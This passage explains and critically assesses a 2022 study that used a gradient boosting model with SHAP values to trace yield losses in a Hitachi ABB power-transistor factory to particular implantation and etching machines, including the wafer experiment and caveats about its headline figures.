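The sink mark study of 2021 ended with its explanations. The best evidence on the next step, finding the cause of a defect, comes from *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* by Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), who worked with a Hitachi ABB factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland. The factory makes power transistors on wafers, thin slices of silicon that it cuts into 62 chips each. The data covered 1,197 production batches, with 3,614 variables from 200 process steps. The outcome was the yield, the share of chips that passed the electrical tests. To keep the real figures secret, the company rescaled the yield so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average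 on this scale was 82.1.

The researchers trained a gradient boosting model to predict the yield. Its average error on unseen batches was 6.2 points, compared with 9.1 for always predicting the average yield. They then averaged the absolute SHAP values of each variable and summed these averages by process step. An implantation step, which shoots impurities into the silicon, had the highest total at 4.18, followed by an etching step at 2.30.

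The variables in these two steps were measurements, so nobody could set them directly. The process engineers pointed out that the measurements might depend on which machine handled the batch, so the researchers averaged the SHAP values for each machine. Two of the three implantation machines and two of the four etching machines had averages between −11 and −14 points, while the best machine in each step had a slightly positive average. The proposed action was to send wafers to the best machine in each step.

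To test it, the factory split a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six and treated them identically except in those two steps. The table shows the rescaled yields.

| Implantation machine | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Best | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Choosing the best machine in both steps raised the yield by 47.8 points, and since all the wafers came from one batch, differences between batches cannot explain the increase. The engineers also found that the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched the wafers, and that the two poor implantation machines tended to shed particles that damaged the chips. The large effect, the controlled comparison and the physical explanation together make a strong case that the etching machine caused losses.

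The case for the implantation machine is weaker. The best machine added 12.4 points when the etching was poor and only 0.3 when it was good. Implantation ranked first in importance but gave the smaller gain. Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used the poor implantation machines more often, and an importance score reflects how often a problem occurs as well as how much damage it does. They also say the two gains cannot be summed, because a chip can fail only once. The 0.3-point difference could also be chance, since there were six wafers per group, from a single batch, and no figures for the variation between wafers.

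The headline 21.7% reduction in yield loss comes from comparing the six best-treated wafers with the average of past production, not with the control group. In that comparison, the rescaled yield rose from 82.1 to 86.0, barely above the past batches' median of about 85.5. Most batches had probably already gone through the better machines, so the gain for ordinary production came from avoiding the occasional bad route. That gain is still valuable, but a factory shouldn't expect an improvement of 47.8 points.

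Senoner and colleagues compared their approach with three alternatives. A linear model found only the implantation step, and adding interactions to it changed nothing. A decision tree suggested that the worst etching machine did no harm. The comparisons left out the simplest check, listing the average yield of the batches each machine handled. With machine differences this large, this might have exposed the etching machine too.

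Hitachi ABB then used the method on another transistor chip with a low yield, and changed two etching steps. Yield loss fell by 51.3% from February–June 2020 to July–August 2020. The comparison had no control group, and because the company had picked the product for its poor yield, some recovery might have come anyway. However, the yield stayed higher throughout July and August, and the company's usual tools had not found the two steps.

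The researchers say that their inferences are based on correlations and that only an experiment can establish whether an action improves quality. They also note that the method can't trace a defect whose cause never varies in the records. If an oven always runs at the same wrong temperature, for example, no model can link the temperature to the defects unless somebody changes it on purpose.
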